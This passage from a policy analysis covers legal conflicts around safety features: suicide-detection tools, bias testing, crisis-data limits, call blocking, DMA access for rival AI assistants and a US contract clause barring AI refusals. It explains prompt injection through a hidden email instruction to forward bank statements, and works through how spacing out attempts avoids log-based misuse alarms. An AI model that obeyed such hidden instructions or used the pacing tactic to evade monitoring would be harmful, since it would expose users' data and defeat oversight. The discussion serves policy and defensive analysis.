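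Rosen gave no reason for the exception. WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU* reports that when journalists asked, a spokesperson cited local sensitivity around the subject and did not specifically mention data protection law. Others blamed the law, including Ashley Winton, a lawyer at McDermott, Will & Emery, who told VICE News that Facebook would need every user's express consent.

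Winton's argument rests on the EU's rules for special-category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and beliefs. The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, prohibits companies from processing such data unless an exception applies. If Facebook labels someone a suicide risk because they posted "I can't do this any more", the label is arguably information about that person's mental health, even though the post is not a medical record. One exception is explicit consent, but a company can hardly obtain it from everyone in advance. Another covers emergencies in which the person is unable to consent. A third covers substantial public interests, but it needs a basis in EU or national law.

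According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook consulted the Commission, its lead EU regulator, in early 2019 about a plan to identify users at risk of suicide or self-harm and pass their details to police and voluntary organisations. Facebook relied on the public-interest exception. The Commission raised concerns about the legal basis and the protection of sensitive data, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first. Facebook agreed that it had more work to do. The commissioner, Helen Dixon, said the project "needed further thinking and analysis", according to The Journal's *DPC paused Facebook's plan to expand its suicide and self-harm prevention tools*.

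In late 2020 Facebook proposed a smaller version that would only remove content that broke its rules. The regulator had no significant concerns as long as content moderation was the sole purpose. According to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020), the software could now hide a post from recommendations in the EU and delete it when very confident that it broke the rules. The software still could not send the post to a human reviewer who might get help for the person who wrote it.

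In the EU, Instagram could automatically delete a distressed person's post, but a reviewer could read it and respond only if another user had reported it. Tara Hopkins, Instagram's European policy director, explained why in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*. Regulators might consider a reviewer's decision about whether to offer help a "mental health assessment", and therefore special-category data.

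Mosseri reported that in the US, between August and October 2020, the software detected more than 80 percent of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services. Friends might have reported some of these people a little later, so the figure does not show how many would have gone without help. It does suggest that waiting for reports from other users misses many cases, or at least delays help.

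Britain kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after leaving the EU. In April 2022, after talks with the British health department and data protection regulator, Meta began sending posts that the software found in the UK to human reviewers, but it still did not do so in the EU. These different results under nearly identical rules on health data suggest that the law was unclear rather than plainly prohibitive. It may have helped that British law, unlike EU law, expressly recognises the safeguarding of people at risk as a public interest that can justify using health data.

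The Irish regulator had good reasons to be cautious. A false alarm could send police to someone's home, and the company making the judgement made its money by profiling its users. But by April 2022 the discussions had lasted more than three years, leaving people in the EU with a weaker safeguard throughout.

AI companies have since made some of their warning systems require the user's agreement. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may alert. Software first flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of suicide. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation. If the reviewer agrees that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way. The message doesn't include any of the chat. OpenAI offers the feature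 in most countries and names its Irish subsidiary as responsible for the data in some of them, which suggests that the feature is available in at least part of the EU.

The design addresses much of the 2017 objection because the user chooses the feature in advance. However, OpenAI's stated legal grounds (its legitimate interests and, in exceptional cases, someone's vital interests) concern the contact's details, not the user's conversation. The feature also does not help people who never set it up. Their main protection is the chatbot's response. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to show local crisis services, which requires no human reviewer and no disclosure to anyone else.

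In February 2026 Instagram announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search for terms about suicide or self-harm. PhilSTAR Life's *Instagram to warn parents when teens search for suicide terms* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada as the first countries, with other regions to follow later in the year. This order is weak evidence of a legal obstacle in the other regions, since companies often launch first in their English-speaking markets.

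### Testing for ethnic bias

The rules on sensitive data can also stop a company from discovering that its product discriminates. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to shortlist job applicants, and the system shortlists 480 of 2,000 equally qualified people, or 24 percent. If the employer knows the applicants' ethnic origin, it may find that the system shortlisted 300 of 1,000 people in one group (30 percent) and 180 of 1,000 in another (18 percent). People in the second group were therefore only 60 percent as likely to be shortlisted as people in the first. Without the ethnic data, the employer sees only the overall shortlisting rate of 24 percent.

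Removing ethnicity from the applications does not prevent bias, because a model can learn the same pattern from names, postcodes or schools. The employer needs ethnicity data to test for that bias directly, but the GDPR restricts its use because ethnic origin is special-category data.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many tools for hiring and credit decisions. It allowed them to process special-category data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover employers that used such tools or providers of systems outside the high-risk class.

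In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened the permission by replacing Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. These newly included firms may use the permission only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The new article does not oblige them to test for bias.

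The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that bias can arise from the way a customer uses a system, and also in systems outside the high-risk class. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits and may shut certain groups out of public services. The regulation also declares bias detection a substantial public interest, which supplies the legal basis that the GDPR's public-interest exception requires, whereas Facebook had no such declaration for its suicide tool.

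In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked that the processing of sensitive data to correct bias remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust protections, the National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq, the final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" standard. A company must therefore show that it cannot correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also limit and document access to the sensitive data, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

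Two of these conditions may hinder good testing. If no other party may have access to the data, the company will find it hard to let an independent auditor repeat the test, although an auditor's result would be more convincing than its own. Under the deletion rule, a company that corrects its model in March and deletes the data on ethnicity cannot use them to check whether a September update has brought the bias back. It would have to collect the data again and justify doing so again.

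The exception lets companies use ethnic data, but they still have to obtain it. An employer that never asked applicants about their origin would have to start asking, and some people will reasonably refuse to give a company information it could use against them. If those who refuse differ from those who answer, the measured rates will be wrong.

### The crisis clause in the SAFE KIDS Act

Many privacy laws contain a purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a bill that Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, goes further. It would require chatbot providers to be able to detect users in crisis before offering a chatbot to children, and would restrict almost every other use of the data involved.

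The bill would require providers to write and follow a crisis-response protocol for any conversation that indicates a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A child in danger would get support and a referral to outside help. If the danger was imminent and the child's account was linked to a parent's, the provider would generally also have to alert the parent.

The next provision would let providers use data collected or processed in connection with the protocol only for crisis detection, response and referral "for the specific user". They could not use the data for training AI systems, developing products, advertising or any other commercial purpose. They also could not share it with a third party, except as necessary to send the alerts.

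Suppose a fourteen-year-old writes that she wants to "unalive" herself, and a provider's classifier misses it because it has not learned this slang. She later uses a plainer word, which triggers the protocol. Her earlier messages are now excellent examples of what the classifier should have caught, but adding them to its training data would count as training an AI system. Even if an engineer only used them to write a better keyword list, the provider would be using her data to benefit other children, not "the specific user", and would arguably be developing a product.

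The meaning of "in connection with" decides how much data the restriction covers. On a narrow reading, it covers only conversations that the classifier flagged. The provider could not learn from correct or false alarms, but it could still learn from a danger that the classifier missed completely and a parent later reported, subject to the bill's other rules. On a broad reading, the restriction covers every conversation that the classifier scans, because scanning is processing. The classifier has to scan every conversation to find children in danger, so the provider could not train anything on its chats. A court would probably hesitate to accept the broad reading, because another part of the bill lets parents decide whether a provider may train on their child's personal information, and that choice would have no effect.

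Parents might not be able to release the crisis data either, because the clause has no exception for consent and the bill bars contracts and policies from waiving its rights and remedies. Nor does the clause exempt data stripped of names. The ban on sharing would also stop a provider from sending flagged conversations to an outside psychologist to judge whether the alarms were correct.

The provider could still improve the classifier in other ways. Its staff could write artificial conversations, or pay young adults to write messages in the language they used as teenagers. It could also license data from researchers who had obtained consent, and test the system through invented accounts. The bill's annual auditors would likewise have to use controlled test accounts rather than children's real communications. Artificial examples are useful for testing known dangers, but they leave out cases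 their writers didn't think of, and those cases would help improve the classifier most.

It is less clear whether the provider could measure how well the classifier works. A strict reading of "solely" would forbid counting last year's false alarms, because a count does not help the specific user. Yet the bill also requires risk assessments to consider "empirical data from actual use", and directs auditors to judge safeguards from de-identified and aggregated evidence. The sensible way to reconcile these provisions is to allow the use of user data for statistics and forbid its use for training, but the bill does not make that distinction.

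The clause rightly protects children who confide in a chatbot during a crisis from having their words used to train a commercial model. A company could also stretch an exception for "improving safety" to cover ordinary product development. A narrower exception could allow only the training of crisis detectors, on data without names, with a deletion date and a ban on reuse. As introduced, the bill would require a working detector but prevent developers from using much of the data that would improve it.

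### Deletion promises and misuse logs

Rules on keeping data usually push companies to delete it. The GDPR requires a company to stop keeping personal data in identifiable form once it no longer needs the data for their stated purpose, though it sets no fixed number of days. Business contracts can be stricter, and the zero-retention agreements described earlier allow no storage.

How long a provider stores its logs affects how well it can detect misuse. In a hypothetical example, a provider's software raises an alarm when its stored logs contain five related attempts to obtain instructions for a weapon. An attacker who knows this and wants to try 100 different wordings can avoid the alarm by making at most four attempts in any storage period, which takes 100 ÷ 4 = 25 periods.

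| Storage period | Time needed for 100 attempts without an alarm |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 × 30 = 750 days, or about two years |
| 7 days | 25 × 7 = 175 days, or about six months |
| None | An afternoon |

Real attackers do not know the threshold and can spread their attempts over many accounts, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. A filter that checks each prompt separately would still run in every row.

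Anthropic's 30-day logs and OpenAI's customer-controlled storage are two ways to handle the conflict between deletion and monitoring. Another is to write an exception into the deletion promise. OpenAI says it keeps a trusted contact's details only as long as they are needed for the feature, but may keep some information longer for "legal, security, or abuse-prevention reasons". Such an exception preserves the safeguard, but users cannot tell from it how long the provider will keep the information.

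Deleting chats is also a safeguard, because a deleted chat cannot leak and employees cannot read it out of curiosity. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting the chats of a large share of its users.

The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to understand whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. For instance, a user who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

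The court's order covered chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that they had never meant to keep. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or those with zero-retention agreements. Zero retention therefore protected customers' data from the order as well as from storage by the provider. This probably gave companies another reason to ask for it, and so made it harder for providers to keep the logs they need to monitor misuse.

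In June OpenAI filed a formal objection to the order in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). It called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that the court had ignored the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users without evidence that such a broad measure was necessary. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. He pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data as part of a legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

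Stein's point answers the complaint that OpenAI broke its promise to users, since the terms had warned them, but not the objection that the order was too broad. The court made OpenAI keep the chats of a vast number of people with no connection to the case in order to preserve evidence about a few. The extra logs were also of little use for catching attackers because OpenAI had to keep them apart from its other data.

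The parties eventually agreed to end the arrangement. Their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, including chats that American users had deleted, but not data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to go on preserving outputs from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on. The exception for Europe probably reflects its privacy laws, which give people a right to have their data erased.

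OpenAI then resisted an order to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. The criticism is fair of data collected for advertising or training, but a provider that took it literally would have no logs to search for attackers.

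### The public register of domain owners

Privacy law can also stop a company from publishing information that outsiders use to protect people. Anyone who registers a domain name, such as one ending in .com, gives contact details to the registrar that sells it. Until 2018, registrars published these details in a directory called WHOIS. An investigator who found a fake bank website could look up its owner's email address, search for other domains registered with that email address and block those domains before the criminals used them. This often worked even when the details were false, because a false email address used to register 200 websites still links them. The directory also showed spammers and stalkers the home addresses of people who just ran a personal website.

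The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain-name system, contractually required registrars to publish their customers' registration details. On 17 May 2018, eight days before the GDPR began to apply, ICANN adopted temporary rules that required registrars to keep collecting these details but hide most personal data from the public. Investigators with a legitimate interest could ask a registrar for the hidden data. The rules also let registrars hide companies' details, although the GDPR protects only living people, and apply the same treatment worldwide. Hiding everything was cheaper and safer for a registrar than sorting its customers one by one.

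Security investigators complained that the change made malicious domains harder to trace. This is plausible, given how they had used the directory, but they were also the people who lost a useful tool. Their complaint does not show whether the public suffered more fraud as a result.

The EU partly restored access to domain registration data in 2022 with a cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive. Under Article 28, member states must require registrars and the operators of domains such as .de to keep accurate registration data and have procedures for verifying them. Registrars and operators must also publish the data that are not personal, which makes many companies' details public again, and answer lawful and properly justified requests for personal data within 72 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to put these rules into national law, and many missed the deadline.

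The 72-hour limit helps investigators who previously got no answer, but a phishing site can do much of its damage in a day. The Directive also does not restore the old search across the whole directory, so an investigator can ask who registered one fake bank website but must already know the names of the other 199 to ask about them.

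## Duties to carry every call and message, and to open systems to rivals

Duties to serve limit which users, calls and messages a company may turn away. American telephone companies have long had such a duty because they are common carriers. The Communications Act of 1934 requires them to provide service on reasonable request, forbids unreasonable practices and unreasonable discrimination, and makes them seek permission before they cut off or impair service to a community. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, interprets it as requiring companies to complete calls, so a company that receives a call for one of its customers must generally put it through, whoever is calling.

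The duty to carry every call protects people from companies that don't want to connect them. In 2007, some long-distance carriers were blocking calls to free conference lines in rural areas because the local telephone companies there charged them high per-minute fees. The FCC told the carriers to stop. Next TV's *FCC Clarifies Robocall Rules* reports that the FCC repeated the principle in 2015, saying that no carrier may "block, choke, reduce or restrict" access.

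### Robocalls

The same duty hindered efforts to block robocalls, automated calls that usually play a recorded message, when they became a common tool of fraud. A caller could dial millions of numbers cheaply and fake the number that appeared on the recipient's screen. Next TV reported that the FCC received more than 215,000 complaints in 2014. When customers asked for blocking tools, some telephone companies said they had no legal authority to offer them, according to Consumer Reports' *FCC proposal clears way for phone companies to stop unwanted robocalls*. Their worry was reasonable because the Act has no express exception for calls that a company thinks are fraudulent, and a company that blocked a genuine call from a hospital could expect a complaint.

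In June 2015 the FCC ruled that phone companies could block calls for customers who asked them to. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), customers had to opt in after learning that the tool might also stop wanted calls. The argument is that customers have a right to refuse calls, so a company that blocks calls on their instructions is not failing in its duty to them.

Opt-in blocking doesn't protect people who never sign up. In November 2017 the FCC (2017) therefore allowed companies to block some calls without asking the customer. They could block calls that appeared to come from numbers that cannot make outgoing calls, such as numbers with nonexistent area codes or numbers that no telephone company has put into use. They could also block a number at its owner's request. A tax office, for example, may have a line that only receives calls, so anyone who seems to be calling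 from it is an impostor. Such blocking rarely stops a legitimate call, but a scammer can avoid it by faking a number that is in use. In its announcement, reproduced by Android Police (2017), the FCC also encouraged companies to set up a simple way to fix blocking errors and prohibited them from blocking 911 calls.

The FCC's next step, in June 2019, was to let companies block suspicious calls by default unless the customer opted out. The agency explained in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) that many companies still offered blocking only to customers who signed up. Its 2015 order, which was meant to remove doubt, had mentioned opt-in programs "in a single sentence". The order did not prohibit other programs, but the mention left companies unsure whether they could go further, which may have weakened protection for four years.

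The 2019 ruling lets companies use any "reasonable analytics" to block calls. A program might look for large bursts of calls, very short calls, numbers dialled in sequence, or many complaints about one line. The FCC declined to prescribe exact criteria because callers could use them to evade the blocking, and because companies need to adapt as calling patterns change. But companies must explain in plain language how the program identifies calls to block, make it easy to opt out, and apply it in a "non-discriminatory, competitively neutral manner". A carrier that also sells conference calls therefore cannot tune its filter to block a rival's conference calls.

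Default blocking will sometimes stop legitimate calls. A school that phones 2,000 parents about a burst pipe makes many brief calls in quick succession, as many scammers do. The phone company may be held responsible for blocking the school, but if it connects a scammer, the customer usually bears the loss. The company therefore has a reason to block too little.

Congress addressed this in the TRACED Act of December 2019, which told the FCC to create a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for anyone who meets stated conditions. Under the FCC's 2020 rules, a company is not liable under the Communications Act for mistakenly blocking a call if it used reasonable analytics that took account of caller ID authentication. In caller ID authentication, the company where a call starts digitally signs it to vouch for the caller's number, and the company at the other end checks the signature.

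In return, the company must publish a contact point for callers who believe it has wrongly blocked them, charge them nothing, and give them at least a status update within 24 hours. If a complaint is valid, the company must promptly stop blocking that number. The 2019 ruling had only described such a procedure as part of a reasonable program. The FCC later made some blocking compulsory, and in 2022 it required the companies that bring foreign calls into the United States to block certain calls.

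The number of robocalls did not fall over these years. The 2016 estimate below comes from the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2017), and the later ones come from YouMail, which makes call-blocking software.

| Year | Estimated US robocalls a month | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.4 billion | Blocking only at the customer's request |
| 2019 | 4.9 billion | Default blocking allowed from June |
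| 2020 | 3.8 billion | Safe harbour; pandemic closes call centres |
| 2021 | 4.2 billion | Large carriers must authenticate caller ID from June |
| 2024 | 4.4 billion | Some blocking compulsory |

These figures are weak evidence of whether blocking works. They include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders, and a swindler whose calls are blocked can respond by dialling more numbers. Complaints are closer to what people experience. The Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national do-not-call list, received about 5 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2021 fiscal year and about 2 million in 2024. But in the same period, caller ID authentication was introduced, regulators shut down some very large robocall operations, and many swindlers moved to text messages. Blocking probably helped, but these totals cannot show how much.

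The companies' behaviour after each ruling suggests that their legal doubts were at least partly sincere. AT&T, for instance, announced default blocking for new customers in July 2019, a month after the FCC allowed it. But some carriers had been selling their better blocking tools as paid extras, which gave them a reason to delay. The FCC said in 2019 that it expected default blocking to be free and would consider requiring this if companies charged.

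### Text messages and the fear of censorship

Carriers had filtered spam from text messages for years without asking permission, because the FCC had never decided whether texting was a common-carrier service. In 2015 Twilio, which sends texts on behalf of businesses, asked the FCC to rule that it was. The FCC refused in December 2018 and classified texting as an "information service", which is exempt from common-carrier duties. It argued that carriers might otherwise be unable to filter spam, and cited estimates that spam made up 2.8 percent of text messages but over half of email.

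Jessica Rosenworcel, the commissioner who dissented, objected that the decision gave customers no new protection against spam and let carriers block and censor messages. In 2007, for example, Verizon had refused to carry a text-message program for NARAL, an abortion-rights group whose supporters had asked to receive the messages. Verizon agreed to carry the program within a day of the refusal becoming public. NARAL would have had a legal complaint under common-carrier rules, but under the 2018 classification it would have had to rely on publicity again.

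Carriers' freedom to filter texts did not keep spam down. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted texts rose from about 3,300 in 2015 to 18,900 in 2022. In 2017 the FCC had allowed telephone companies to block calls from certain kinds of invalid and unused numbers, and in 2023 it required mobile carriers to block texts from the same kinds of numbers. The rules on these numbers are now similar, but the law starts from opposite defaults. A mobile carrier may filter texts as it likes except where a specific rule applies, while a telephone company must carry every call unless an exception applies. The approach to calls took longer to work out, but it treats senders better and gives wrongly blocked callers a remedy.

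### Viewpoint rules for platforms and email

Texas applied the idea of common carriage to social media in 2021. Its law HB 20 prohibits platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing, hiding or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they express. Platforms may still remove unlawful content, incitement to crime and certain threats of violence, and may act on requests from organisations that fight the sexual exploitation of children.

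Much harmful but legal material falls outside these exceptions. A platform that removes posts praising starvation diets but leaves up posts warning against them has arguably discriminated by viewpoint. It could comply by removing every post about extreme dieting, but that would remove the warnings too.

A separate section of HB 20 bars email providers from intentionally impeding a message because of its content, unless another law authorises the blocking or the provider reasonably believes in good faith that the message contains malicious code, obscene or sexual material, or other illegal material. Texas also lets providers block commercial email that they reasonably believe violates the state's spam law. Filters can therefore still stop malware and most fraud. Lawful but unsolicited bulk mail, such as repeated fundraising appeals from a political campaign, is the difficult case. A spam filter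 that gives weight to phrases like "final notice" blocks messages partly because of their content, and none of the exceptions clearly covers this. A filter that uses only the sender's reputation and the number of recipient complaints would be safer legally but easier to evade.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged HB 20's social media sections and a similar Florida law, but not the Texas email section. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, gave Gmail's filtering of incoming messages as an example of what they might cover. She also wrote that a platform that selects and arranges posts in a feed is engaged in expression protected by the First Amendment, and that a state may not interfere just to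 improve the balance of views. This reasoning makes the feed rules hard to defend, but it does not settle the status of email or direct messages, where a provider mostly delivers what other people send and has a weaker claim to be expressing anything.

In 2022, *Left or Right*, a study by Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University, added data to the dispute over email by measuring how spam filters treated campaign messages during the 2020 election. The researchers opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, subscribed them to the mailing lists of 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates, and collected more than 318,000 emails over five months. In accounts where the researchers left the messages untouched, Gmail sent about 68 percent of emails from Republican candidates to spam but only 8 percent of those from Democrats. Outlook sent 96 percent of Democratic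 emails and 75 percent of Republican emails to spam. Yahoo also filtered a larger share of Democratic emails, by about 14 percentage points.

The study shows large differences in outcome but does not show that anyone at Google intended them, and the researchers saw no reason to believe that the companies were trying to influence voters. A filter learns from what people report as spam, so the difference could come from how often each party's campaigns sent mail, how they built their lists, or how recipients reacted. The gap in Gmail also shrank considerably when the researchers moved messages from the spam folder to the inbox, as an interested supporter might. The figures for untouched accounts therefore exaggerate the effect on such supporters, though they may be about right for people who never open their spam folder.

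The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail usually delivered more than 90 percent of the committee's emails to inboxes, but that the rate fell almost to zero for a few days at the end of each month, when fundraising matters most. This pattern fits both deliberate suppression and a filter that reacts to a monthly surge of appeals and the complaints that follow. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in August 2023, finding that the RNC had not adequately alleged bad faith and that federal immunity for content moderation protected Google. He dismissed an amended version in July 2024, and the RNC appealed.

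As a compromise, Google also ran a pilot program, approved by the Federal Election Commission, in which campaign emails skipped the spam filter until the recipient objected. The program began in September 2022, but the RNC did not join, and Google ended it in January 2023. In August 2025, after the lawsuit, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google that filtering Republican senders differently might be an unfair or deceptive practice. Google replied that its filters apply the same signals to every sender.

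A similar rule for chatbots would create problems for AI safeguards. A classifier that stops a model from writing recruitment material for a violent movement treats that movement's viewpoint differently from its opponents'. A rule against deliberate political discrimination would probably allow this classifier, but a rule based on comparing refusal rates across political camps would not, unless every camp made dangerous requests equally often.

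### Opening phones to rival assistants

Competition law can require a company to open its systems to rivals as well as customers. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes this duty on gatekeepers, large platforms that many businesses depend on to reach consumers. Article 6(4) requires gatekeepers to allow other companies' apps and app stores on their devices. Article 6(7) requires interoperability, so rival products must be able to use the same operating system features as the gatekeeper's own products. If Google's assistant can read the screen of an Android phone, other companies' assistants must be able to read it too.

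Both articles allow some safeguards, but Article 6(4) allows more than Article 6(7). Under Article 6(7), according to the European Commission's summary, a gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of the operating system and the device's features if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper duly justifies them. Article 6(4) has the same exception for integrity and, according to a European Commission document, a second one for settings that let users protect their own security, provided that users turn them on themselves. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2025) complained in October 2025 that Apple's restrictions on outside apps and app stores are neither strictly necessary nor proportionate.

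In March 2025, the European Commission ordered Apple to open nine iPhone connectivity features to other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. Apple argued that this endangered users' security and privacy. Crofts (2025), in *Apple’s EU interoperability order founded on narrow view of ecosystem ‘integrity’*, reports that officials read the "integrity" exception in Article 6(7) narrowly and did not accept Apple's subjective trust in other companies as a criterion. According to the Commission's reasoning, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but chose only integrity. The Commission added that trust is an assessment "exclusively within the gatekeeper's control" that nobody else can verify.

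That makes sense for headphones but is harder to apply to an AI assistant that can read a user's messages and order goods. The assistant can do serious harm, such as leaking a private conversation to a stranger, while the operating system works as designed and the phone's integrity is arguably intact.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival assistants use Android, and in April it published draft measures. Apple (2026) criticized the draft in a response of 13 May, although the measures would not bind it. Its main technical concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads. For example, an email might contain an invisible instruction to forward the user's bank statements. This may do little damage if the assistant can only answer questions, but an assistant that can operate other apps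 may carry out the instruction.

Apple also argued that the draft relied too heavily on users' consent. It cited a survey of 205 people who had to decide which data an AI agent could see. Ninety percent gave the agent more access than it needed, and 78.2 percent agreed to share unnecessary data when the agent wrongly declared it necessary. Asking for consent is therefore a weak safeguard against a dishonest app. But Apple lets Mac programs record the screen and control other programs once the user agrees, so it evidently sees some value in consent.

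The final decision, adopted on 16 July 2026, partly addressed the critics' concerns. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features that Google must open free of charge, most of them by August 2027. Google may limit access to five of these to services that meet objective and non-discriminatory standards of privacy, security and integrity. These five include screen automation, in which an assistant operates other apps by imitating the user, and access to the data that apps store on the phone. Google and independent third parties will certify applicants and must decide within four weeks. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause users immediate harm.

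The five restricted features do not closely match the dangers Apple listed. They do not include continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which Apple had singled out as especially risky. Rivals will get this access on the same user-consent terms as Google. The special conditions also do not apply to the AI models built into the phone. Apple had feared that Google would have to provide these models even to developers it knew were abusing them. Google can still invoke the general exception for integrity, but the 2025 decision on Apple suggests that this exception will apply only narrowly.

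Others object that Google will now examine its own competitors. Wolters Kluwer observes that the five restricted features are almost exactly those that matter most to a rival assistant. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" give it considerable discretion. The four-week limit prevents Google from delaying an application indefinitely, but Google could still refuse it for a vague reason.

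Google nevertheless challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also appealed a companion order to share data from its search engine with rivals, including chatbots that offer search. Google argues that the orders weaken privacy safeguards and create new security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The search order requires Google to anonymise the data. It also lets Google first assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google considers these protections inadequate and says users have not been told about the sharing or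 agreed to it.

### Security or market power

Apple responded to the same duty by withholding its product. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced on 8 June that its new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, because regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. A European Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. Both statements are accurate but incomplete. The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple considers unsafe.

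Apple had proposed a Trusted System Agent, part of the operating system, to handle requests from rival assistants. The agent would check each request, pass on only the necessary data and carry out the action, asking the user to confirm it where appropriate. This is a sound design, since an assistant that never receives bank statements cannot leak them. But Apple also wanted 18 months to phase it in (Quartz, 2026), and the European Commission refused. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that officials concluded Apple wanted to launch its own assistant before it allowed effective competition. In mid-August there was still no timetable for an EU launch on iPhones and iPads, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

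Security is a weaker justification for the delay than for the agent. If the agent was not ready, Apple could have held back Siri AI until it was, which is in effect what happened in the EU. An exemption would have given Apple an 18-month head start in a market where users may well keep the first assistant they learn to use. Apple could answer that European users go without a useful product in the meantime, and that an exemption would take nothing from its rivals that they already had.

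An equal-access rule can also backfire. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that Google could most easily treat everyone equally by withdrawing the deep integration of its own assistant, Gemini, from the EU. Rivals would then have equal but very limited access. So far Google has gone to court instead.

Apple's motives are mixed. It asked German legislators for a proportionality test that would make regulators consider safety, security and privacy. This would fill a gap in Article 6(7), but in the same submission Apple also asked for the article to be repealed or completely overhauled. The security risks are real whatever Apple's motives, but most also apply to the gatekeepers' own assistants. A hidden instruction in an email can mislead Gemini or Siri as well as a competitor's product. This is a reason to restrict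 what any assistant may do, for example by requiring confirmation before every payment, rather than which companies may offer one.

Some restrictions have to depend on who the developer is, because a confirmation screen will not make a fraudulent developer behave better. For those restrictions, the European Commission could have applicants certified, and their appeals heard, by a body that Google does not choose, and could require Google's own assistant to pass the same tests. Google could still suspend an assistant in an emergency but would have to defend each suspension afterwards. Apple objects that only the maker of the operating system has the expertise to judge. That objection is a good reason to let Google give evidence on each applicant, but it does not justify letting Google decide.

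## Contracts and licences that forbid restrictions on use

An AI company can take on a duty like a common carrier's by signing a contract with a large customer that insists on using its product without the company's restrictions. In 2026 the US government tried to put such a duty into its standard terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, published a draft clause for AI purchases on 6 March. The government had publicly broken with Anthropic a week earlier over the company's limits on military use, and *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, mentions that break as the backdrop.

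### What the March draft would have blocked

GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required the vendor to give the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", which the draft did not define. This prohibition did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The clause prevailed over any conflicting terms set by the vendor.

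The fate of a safeguard therefore depended largely on where the vendor had built it.

| Safeguard | Likely position under the March draft |
|---|---|
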